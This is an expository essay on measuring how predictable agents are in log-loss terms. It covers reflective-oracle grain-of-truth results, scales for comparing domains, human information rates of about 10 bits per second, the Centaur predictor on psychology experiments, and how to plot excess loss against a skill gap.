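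Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small set of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains the best response to any beliefs about its members. Each policy cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action, it no longer contains the best response.

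Their general solution uses a reflective oracle, which is a hypothetical device. A program can ask it whether some program, possibly the one asking, will output 1 with a probability greater than a given number, such as 1/2. If the probability is higher or lower than that number, the oracle must answer correctly. If they are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle handles the defiant agent by answering at random. Such an agent can be written as a program that queries the oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, then produces the other. Any definite answer would be false, so the oracle can only be consistent if it gives each answer with equal probability, which makes the program's output a fair coin flip. A predictor with access to the oracle correctly assigns 50% to each output. Its loss is still 1 bit per action, but all of that is now the agent's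 own entropy instead of excess loss.

With this oracle, Leike and colleagues construct a set that contains every computable policy and the best responses of players who learn from the set. This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, because the two results concern different games. A predictor can give positive weight only to a countable list of policies, and Leike and colleagues consider games that a program can describe, possibly with the oracle's help. Foster and Young draw the payoffs from a continuous range, where almost all numbers are uncomputable.

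No program can compute the oracle's answers either. Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate one such oracle with guesses that eventually settle near the right answers, but nobody can tell when the guesses have settled. Their solution therefore shows that it is logically possible for agents to predict each other well, but it doesn't supply a usable predictor.

Even a player with a grain of truth may act badly if it doesn't know the game. In one example, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds but could win them all by playing the opposite of the pattern. It never tries, because it starts out believing that if it deviates, it will probably never receive anything again. Both players learn to predict what happens along the path they follow, so their excess loss per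 round goes to zero, but they never learn what would happen if they left it.

Leike and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. The randomness makes players explore. Over time, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response to the others approaches 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach and again shows that play converges close to an equilibrium when the players start without knowing the game.

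## Comparing unpredictability across domains

Two given win rates imply the same minimum excess loss in chess, poker or any other contest. Measured losses are harder to compare, because which domain looks less predictable can depend on the scale used. For example, in hypothetical domain A, an agent picks one of 32 moves at each turn of a game. In hypothetical domain B, it picks one of about a million commands at each step of a software task. An episode is one whole game or task.

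| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss per action (bits) | 2 | 6 |
| Loss with equal chances (bits) | 5 | 20 |
| Actions per episode | 40 | 10 |
| Seconds per action | 10 | 20 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 64 |
| Loss per second (bits) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Loss per episode (bits) | 80 | 60 |
| Share of the baseline loss left | 40% | 30% |

Agents in B are more unpredictable per action and per second, but agents in A are more unpredictable per episode. The predictor also removes a smaller share of the baseline loss in A. In practice, the next action is harder to predict in B, while complete records of episodes take more space to store in A.

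Subtracting the agents' own entropy can change the ranking again. Suppose that entropy is 1.5 bits per action in A and 2 bits in B. The predictor then leaves 0.5 of the 3.5 removable bits in A, or 14%, and 4 of the 18 in B, or 22%. The excess loss per episode is 20 bits in A and 40 in B, even though A has the larger total loss per episode.

### How well each scale holds up

A scale for comparing domains shouldn't depend on details unrelated to the agent. The table shows how each scale changes when a researcher describes the actions differently or changes the length of the task.

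| Scale | Re-encoding | Irrelevant options | Finer time steps | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per action | Changes | Same | Falls | Same |
| Perplexity | Changes | Same | Falls | Same |
| Bits per second | Same | Same | Rises | Same |
| Bits per episode | Same | Same | Rises | Rises |
| Share of baseline left | Same | Falls | Falls | Same |
| Share of removable loss left | Same | Falls | Falls | Same |
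| Excess loss per episode | Same | Same | Levels off | Rises |

The entries hold only if the re-encoding is lossless and the researcher converts the forecast and the baseline along with the actions. Suppose someone splits each of B's commands into four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and recomputes the equal-chances baseline token by token instead of converting it. The baseline rises from 20 bits per command to 62, because it now includes every meaningless string of four tokens, and the share left falls from 30% to 10%.

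Adding options that the agent never takes and the predictor already rules out lowers the two shares only if the baseline gives every option an equal chance. The shares stay the same if the baseline is the agent's overall action frequencies.

Finer time steps raise the entropy per hour when the timing of an action is uncertain. In the example of someone who changes place in 12% of hours, the timing alone had an entropy of 0.53 bits per hour. With half-hour steps, the chance of leaving is about 6% per step, and the entropy is 0.33 bits per step, or 0.66 bits per hour. The hourly figure is higher because the record now shows more precisely when the person left.

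Longer tasks leave the averages alone only if the extra actions resemble the earlier ones and come at the same pace.

No scale keeps its value in every column of the table. Bits per second has only one weakness there, but it also depends on how quickly the agent acts. If agents in A took 20 seconds per move instead of 10, their loss would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 bits per second, even though each move would be just as hard to predict.

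### Ten bits per second

Psychologists began measuring human performance in bits per second soon after Shannon published his theory. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts that in 1952 Hick timed people as they chose among varying numbers of options. Their reaction times rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of options. Each doubling adds 1 bit, so going from four options to eight adds about as much time as going from two to four. Fitts later found a fairly constant information rate for aimed movements.

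Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected such measurements from very different activities and concluded that people work at about 10 bits per second in all of them. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, so the ratio is about 100 million. Their main example is a typist who copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second. Using Shannon's work, they take the entropy of English to be about 1 bit per character, which gives 10 bits per second. These are some of their other figures:

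| Activity | What counts as the information | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of $2^{65}$ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | One of $2^{226}$ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 characters per second at 1 bit each | 28–45 |
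| Recognising drawings of objects | About two out of a thousand nouns in half a second | 30–50 |

Measuring unpredictability requires a rule for what counts as an action. Zheng and Meister point out that the entropy of a second of behavior depends on whether the observer records a toe scratch in microns or centimetres. They resolve this by giving the person a task. For a typist, yawns and blinks count as noise. Different keystrokes count as different actions, but holding a key for 91 milliseconds counts as the same action as holding it for 92, because the text is the same.

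They define the rate as a mutual information,

$$I=H(A)-H(A\mid C),$$

where $A$ is what the person does in a second and $C$ is the whole context, including the task and the person's earlier actions. For a typist who makes no mistakes, the manuscript determines every keystroke, so $H(A\mid C)$ is zero.

The rate measures how much information about the situation the agent's behavior carries, so it can be high even when an observer who sees the same situation can predict the agent perfectly. Someone reading the manuscript over the typist's shoulder could forecast the keystrokes with almost no loss. The 10 bits per second is the loss of a predictor who knows English and the text so far but can't see the manuscript. A person who ignored the manuscript and hit keys at random would be much harder to predict, but their rate would be zero by this definition, because the context wouldn't reduce the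 entropy of their actions.

The result also depends on the predictor. The same typist produces 47.5 bits per second for a predictor that knows only the alphabet and gives the 27 symbols equal probability. The figure would be about 16 at the average loss of Cover and King's gamblers, and Shannon's bounds put it between 6 and 13.

Zheng and Meister use different predictors for different tasks. For typing and reading, the predictor uses knowledge of English and the preceding text. For the cube and the cards, it assigns every arrangement equal probability, which is correct because the scramble and the shuffle are random. For the strategy video game StarCraft, they apply the estimate of 1 bit per keystroke from English without measuring how predictable the players' keystrokes are. At 1,000 actions per minute, this gives 16.7 bits per second, the figure in their appendix, though their summary table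 lists 10.

The figure of about 7 bits per second for Tetris seems to be a mistake. Zheng and Meister assume 36 equally likely placements for each piece and three to four pieces per second. Since $\log_2 36$ is 5.17 bits, these numbers give 16 to 21 bits per second.

These problems barely affect their main point, because an error of a factor of two or three is tiny next to a factor of 100 million. The errors matter more when comparing one human activity with another. The rates run from 4.9 to about 50, and Zheng and Meister consider their rougher estimates reliable to within a factor of 2. The ratio of two such estimates could be wrong by a factor of 4, so we can't tell from these data whether StarCraft players produce more information than typists.

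The figures also come mostly from people working near their limit. A chess player who takes 10 seconds over a move with a loss of 2 bits produces 0.2 bits per second, a fiftieth of the typist's rate. That ratio is a poor measure of how much more predictable chess players are than typists, because it also depends on how long the player takes to move.

### Fingers, joints and flies

Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that information enters the brain through perception at about the same rate as typists produce it, so finger speed alone doesn't explain the typists' rate. The cube result supports him, because 11.8 bits per second is the rate during the inspection, before the competitor starts to solve the cube.

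Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. He told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", although he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates the information rate of human posture. If each of 14 groups of joints can be in ten positions, and an observer records them ten times per second, describing the body takes 14 × 3.32 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. But this calculation treats every position as equally likely at every reading. A person standing perfectly still would also score 465 bits per second, although anyone who had seen the previous reading could predict the next one. Measuring the actual loss, rather than this equal-chances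 baseline, would require a predictor that models how bodies move.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) accepts the low rate of 10 bits per second but interprets it as the rate of high-level choices. A skilled Rubik's cube solver chooses which face to turn or which learned sequence to use only a few times per second. Gripping the cube, coordinating the fingers and correcting by touch all happen within one choice, so the measure doesn't count them separately. On this reading, the rate describes behavior at a different level than posture does. Jiang also leaves open whether people have a faster inner stream of plans that natural behavior doesn't reveal.

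The same problem affects comparisons between species. Zheng and Meister calculated a rate of 0.62 bits per second from published recordings of a tethered fly that turned to follow its moving surroundings. That is a sixteenth of the typist's rate, which covers everything that matters to the task. The fly's rate, as they acknowledge, covers only one dimension of its flight.

### One predictor for 160 experiments

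Zheng and Meister kept the unit fixed and varied the predictor. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, did nearly the opposite by scoring a single predictor, Centaur, on a large collection of psychology experiments. They transcribed 160 experiments, including gambling tasks, memory tests and planning problems, into ordinary text. The collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They built Centaur by training the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict those choices, adding adjustable parameters equal in number to 0.15% of the model's own. The training counted log-loss only on people's responses, not on the instructions.

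The main test of Centaur used 90% of the participants in each experiment for training and the rest for scoring. The loss for each response was the sum of its token losses. Centaur's average loss per response was 0.44 nats, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a set of models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat those specialised models in all but one experiment.

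The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments outside the training data. One was a version of the two-step task with magic carpets in place of spaceships. Another was a gambling task called Maggie's farm, in which people choose among three options. The losses below are in nats per response, and the equal-chances column follows from the number of options.

| Experiment | Equal chances | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
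|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | 1.10 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

Whether people seem less predictable in the two-step task or in Maggie's farm depends on the predictor and on whether its loss is divided by the baseline loss. Centaur's loss was higher in the two-step task, the specialised models' loss was higher in Maggie's farm, and Llama's losses were almost equal. The specialised models' losses differed greatly in nats, but were almost the same as shares of the baseline loss, at 88% in the two-step task and 89% in Maggie's farm. Centaur's loss was 74% of the baseline in the two-step task and 38% in Maggie's farm.

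Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers prepared the predictors. They gave each specialised model one set of parameters for all participants, and for the new experiments they took those parameters from the most similar experiment in the training data. For Maggie's farm, the most similar experiment was a task with two options, and the model transferred badly. Centaur receives a participant's whole session up to the current choice and may pick up that person's habits. The comparison is a fair test of Centaur against existing practice, but the loss of 0.98 nats is weak evidence of how predictable people are.

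Centaur's loss in a third new domain shows why the number of options matters. On logical reasoning problems based on a law school admission test, its loss averaged 1.65 nats. That would be slightly worse than giving every answer equal probability if people had five options (1.61 nats), and much better if they had ten (2.30 nats).

Unpredictability varies widely around the overall average of 0.44 nats. Binz and colleagues report a spread of 0.49 nats across experiments (presumably a standard deviation), more than three times Centaur's average gain over Llama. The average also weights every response equally, so experiments with many participants or long sessions dominate it.

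Following Hick, they also used the entropy of each model's forecasts to predict how long people took to respond, on nearly four million responses. The statistical model accounted for 87% of the variance with Centaur's entropies, against 75% with Llama's and 77% with the specialised models'. These percentages include variation that the statistical model attributes to stable differences between groups of responses, so entropy alone explains less. If people take longer over choices with more entropy, bits per second will vary less between tasks than bits per choice, which may be one reason why Zheng and Meister's activities look so similar.

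### What critics say about Centaur

The main criticism concerns what Centaur reveals about the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues accuse its defenders of an "ascription fallacy", inferring that the model works the way people do because its behavior matches theirs. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but by different mechanisms. Because Centaur was trained to match human choices, Da Pelo and colleagues consider good agreement unsurprising and compatible with many different mechanisms.

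This objection is a strong one against a theory of cognition, but it does little to undermine a measure of predictability. If Centaur forecasts new participants well, those participants were predictable from the available information, however the model works internally. The critics also worry that Psych-101 may contain hidden regularities that help Centaur succeed, and this matters more here. For instance, a predictor could learn from the way the researchers wrote up an experiment, and its loss would then be lower than that of someone who had watched the participants.

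Da Pelo and colleagues report that other models nearly match Centaur on the two-step task, but this evidence is unreliable because those models' prompts included the current round's reward.

Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 leans heavily towards learning and decision-making, and towards participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. They also note that it excludes experiments that can't be written as text. An average over Psych-101 is therefore an average over tasks that psychologists have found convenient, and would be a poor estimate of how predictable people are in daily life.

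Centaur is also not a neutral measure for other kinds of agent. In one experiment, participants predicted either the choices of people in economic games or those of an artificial agent with matching statistics. In the participant's role, Centaur predicted people correctly 64% of the time and the artificial agent 35% of the time. The original human participants had shown the same pattern. If Centaur had a higher loss on a software agent than on a person, the most likely explanation would be that the software behaves unlike a person.

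One clear use of a shared predictor is to stand in for the floor on loss in experiments too small to estimate it directly. Binz and colleagues did this for an experiment in which fewer than 100 participants chose between two products after seeing expert ratings. They first built a simple model from a strategy suggested by a language model other than Centaur. It scored 181.7 on a measure that combines the loss with a penalty for extra parameters, where lower is better, and Centaur scored 72.5. They then examined the choices that only Centaur predicted well, and used them to find a simple model that scored 71.7. The first model's gap to Centaur had shown that much of its loss was removable.

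### Excess loss against the gap in skill

Neither project tests whether smarter agents are harder to predict, because neither varies how much better the agent is than the predictor. A suitable experiment would measure the excess loss at several skill gaps in several domains and plot one curve per domain.

The horizontal axis needs a measure of skill that means the same thing in every domain. Log-odds of success are the best candidate. Let the agent succeed at a share $u$ of the tasks, or win a share $u$ of games against certain opponents, and let the predictor succeed at a share $v$ of the same tasks or games. The gap is

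$$g=\log_{10}\frac{u/(1-u)}{v/(1-v)}.$$

A gap of 1 means the agent's odds of success are ten times the predictor's. In chess without draws, this is a difference of 400 Elo points. In a set of programming problems, an agent that solves four in five has odds of 4, and a predictor that solves two in seven has odds of 0.4, so the gap is also 1.

As in the win-rate bound, $v$ can be the success rate of an imitator that samples from the predictor's forecasts. If the predictor already plays as well as it can, $v$ can also be the predictor's own success rate.

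The vertical axis should show excess loss per episode, because success belongs to a whole game or task. Invented results for two domains might look like this:

| Gap $g$ | Excess loss in A (bits per episode) | Excess loss in B (bits per episode) | Most that win rates alone can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 24 | 20 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 28 | 35 | 3.1 |

The last column gives the win-rate bound, in bits per episode, for the opponents or tasks that make it largest.

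At equal skill, agents are harder to predict in A than in B, perhaps because A offers many equally good moves and players settle into different habits. The slope matters more for the argument about smarter agents. Each tenfold increase in the odds adds 4 bits in A and 15 in B, so skill makes agents much harder to predict in B and only slightly harder in A. A single measurement at a gap of 1 would have made A look like the more troublesome domain.

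The closest existing results are Maia 1100's minimum excess losses on three groups of chess players. These rise with the players' skill, but they are only lower bounds, cover a single domain, and don't include a success rate for the network.

### What a fair curve requires

The predictors have to match across domains. If the researcher uses a specialised network for chess and a general language model for negotiation, the difference between the curves may come from the predictors. Using the same language model in both domains helps, but the model may still be much better trained on chess than on negotiation.

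Training data therefore have to be comparable as well. A predictor trained on ten million chess games and a thousand negotiations will probably make negotiators look unpredictable. Matching the number of episodes helps, though a thousand may be plenty in a simple domain and too few in a complex one. The researcher can train each predictor on a tenth of the data, then on all of it, and check whether the excess loss is still falling. The data should also contain equally little of the stronger agents' own behavior in each domain. Otherwise, the predictor in one domain will have learned more about the agent it is predicting than the predictor in the other.

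Finally, the researcher has to subtract the agent's own entropy from the loss separately at each skill level. Stronger agents may be less random, in which case the total loss could stay flat while the excess loss rises. Deterministic software makes this step easy because its own entropy is zero. One program can also supply several skill levels. For example, a chess engine could examine 100, 1,000 or 10,000 positions per move, which changes its strength but keeps most of its style. For people, an experimenter can usually get only a lower limit on the excess loss, from the difference between two predictors' losses, as with Maia 1100.

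The definition of an episode affects both axes. If an episode is one game and a player wins 10 games in 11 against the predictor, the gap is 1. If an episode is a best-of-three match, the same player wins 97.7% of matches and the gap rises to 1.6. The excess loss per episode also rises. If every game contributes equally, it rises by a factor of about 2.2, the average number of games in a match.

### Where skill has no common scale

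Log-odds require an agreed definition of success, which many activities lack. Choosing where to go for lunch has no winning outcome, and two people who divide money differently in an economic game may want different things. Zheng and Meister leave out dancing and dreaming for a related reason: they can't separate signal from noise without a criterion for a correct result. Researchers can still measure the excess loss in such activities, but they can't plot it against skill.

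In other domains, agents can succeed or fail, but a single number can't describe how well they do. Among three rock-paper-scissors programs, A might beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, so none is the strongest. In Tetris, success could mean surviving for one minute or for ten, and the gap between two players depends on which threshold is used.

The scale also doesn't work when a measured success rate is 0% or 100%. A predictor that fails all 50 tasks in a test has measured odds of zero, which makes the gap infinite. Its true success rate could be as high as about 6%, so the test gives only a lower limit on the gap.

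The size of the gap also depends on the tasks. Suppose an agent solves 90% of a set of hard problems and the predictor solves 10%, so the ratio of their odds is 81. If the researcher adds an equal number of problems that both always solve, the success rates become 95% and 55%, and the ratio falls to about 16, although their abilities haven't changed. Luck also shrinks the gap. In a game that depends mostly on dice, an expert might win only 60% of games against a beginner, which is a gap of less than 0.2. Equal gaps in chess and backgammon therefore mean equal advantages in results, but not necessarily equal differences in intelligence.

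### What a published comparison should state

A reader can check a ranking, or convert it to another scale, only if the authors give these facts for each domain:

- who or what the predictor was, what it trained on, how much of the agent's earlier behavior it had seen, and what it saw before each forecast
- what counted as one action, how many actions an episode contained, and how long each took
- which situations entered the average, with what weights, and what the researchers left out
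- the total log-loss and its unit, with a margin of error, before and after any correction for overconfidence or forecasts of zero
- the baseline and its loss on the same actions
- the agent's own entropy and the method of estimating it, or a statement that only an upper bound was available
- the success rates of the agent and the predictor, with the tasks or opponents that produced them, if the comparison makes any claim about skill
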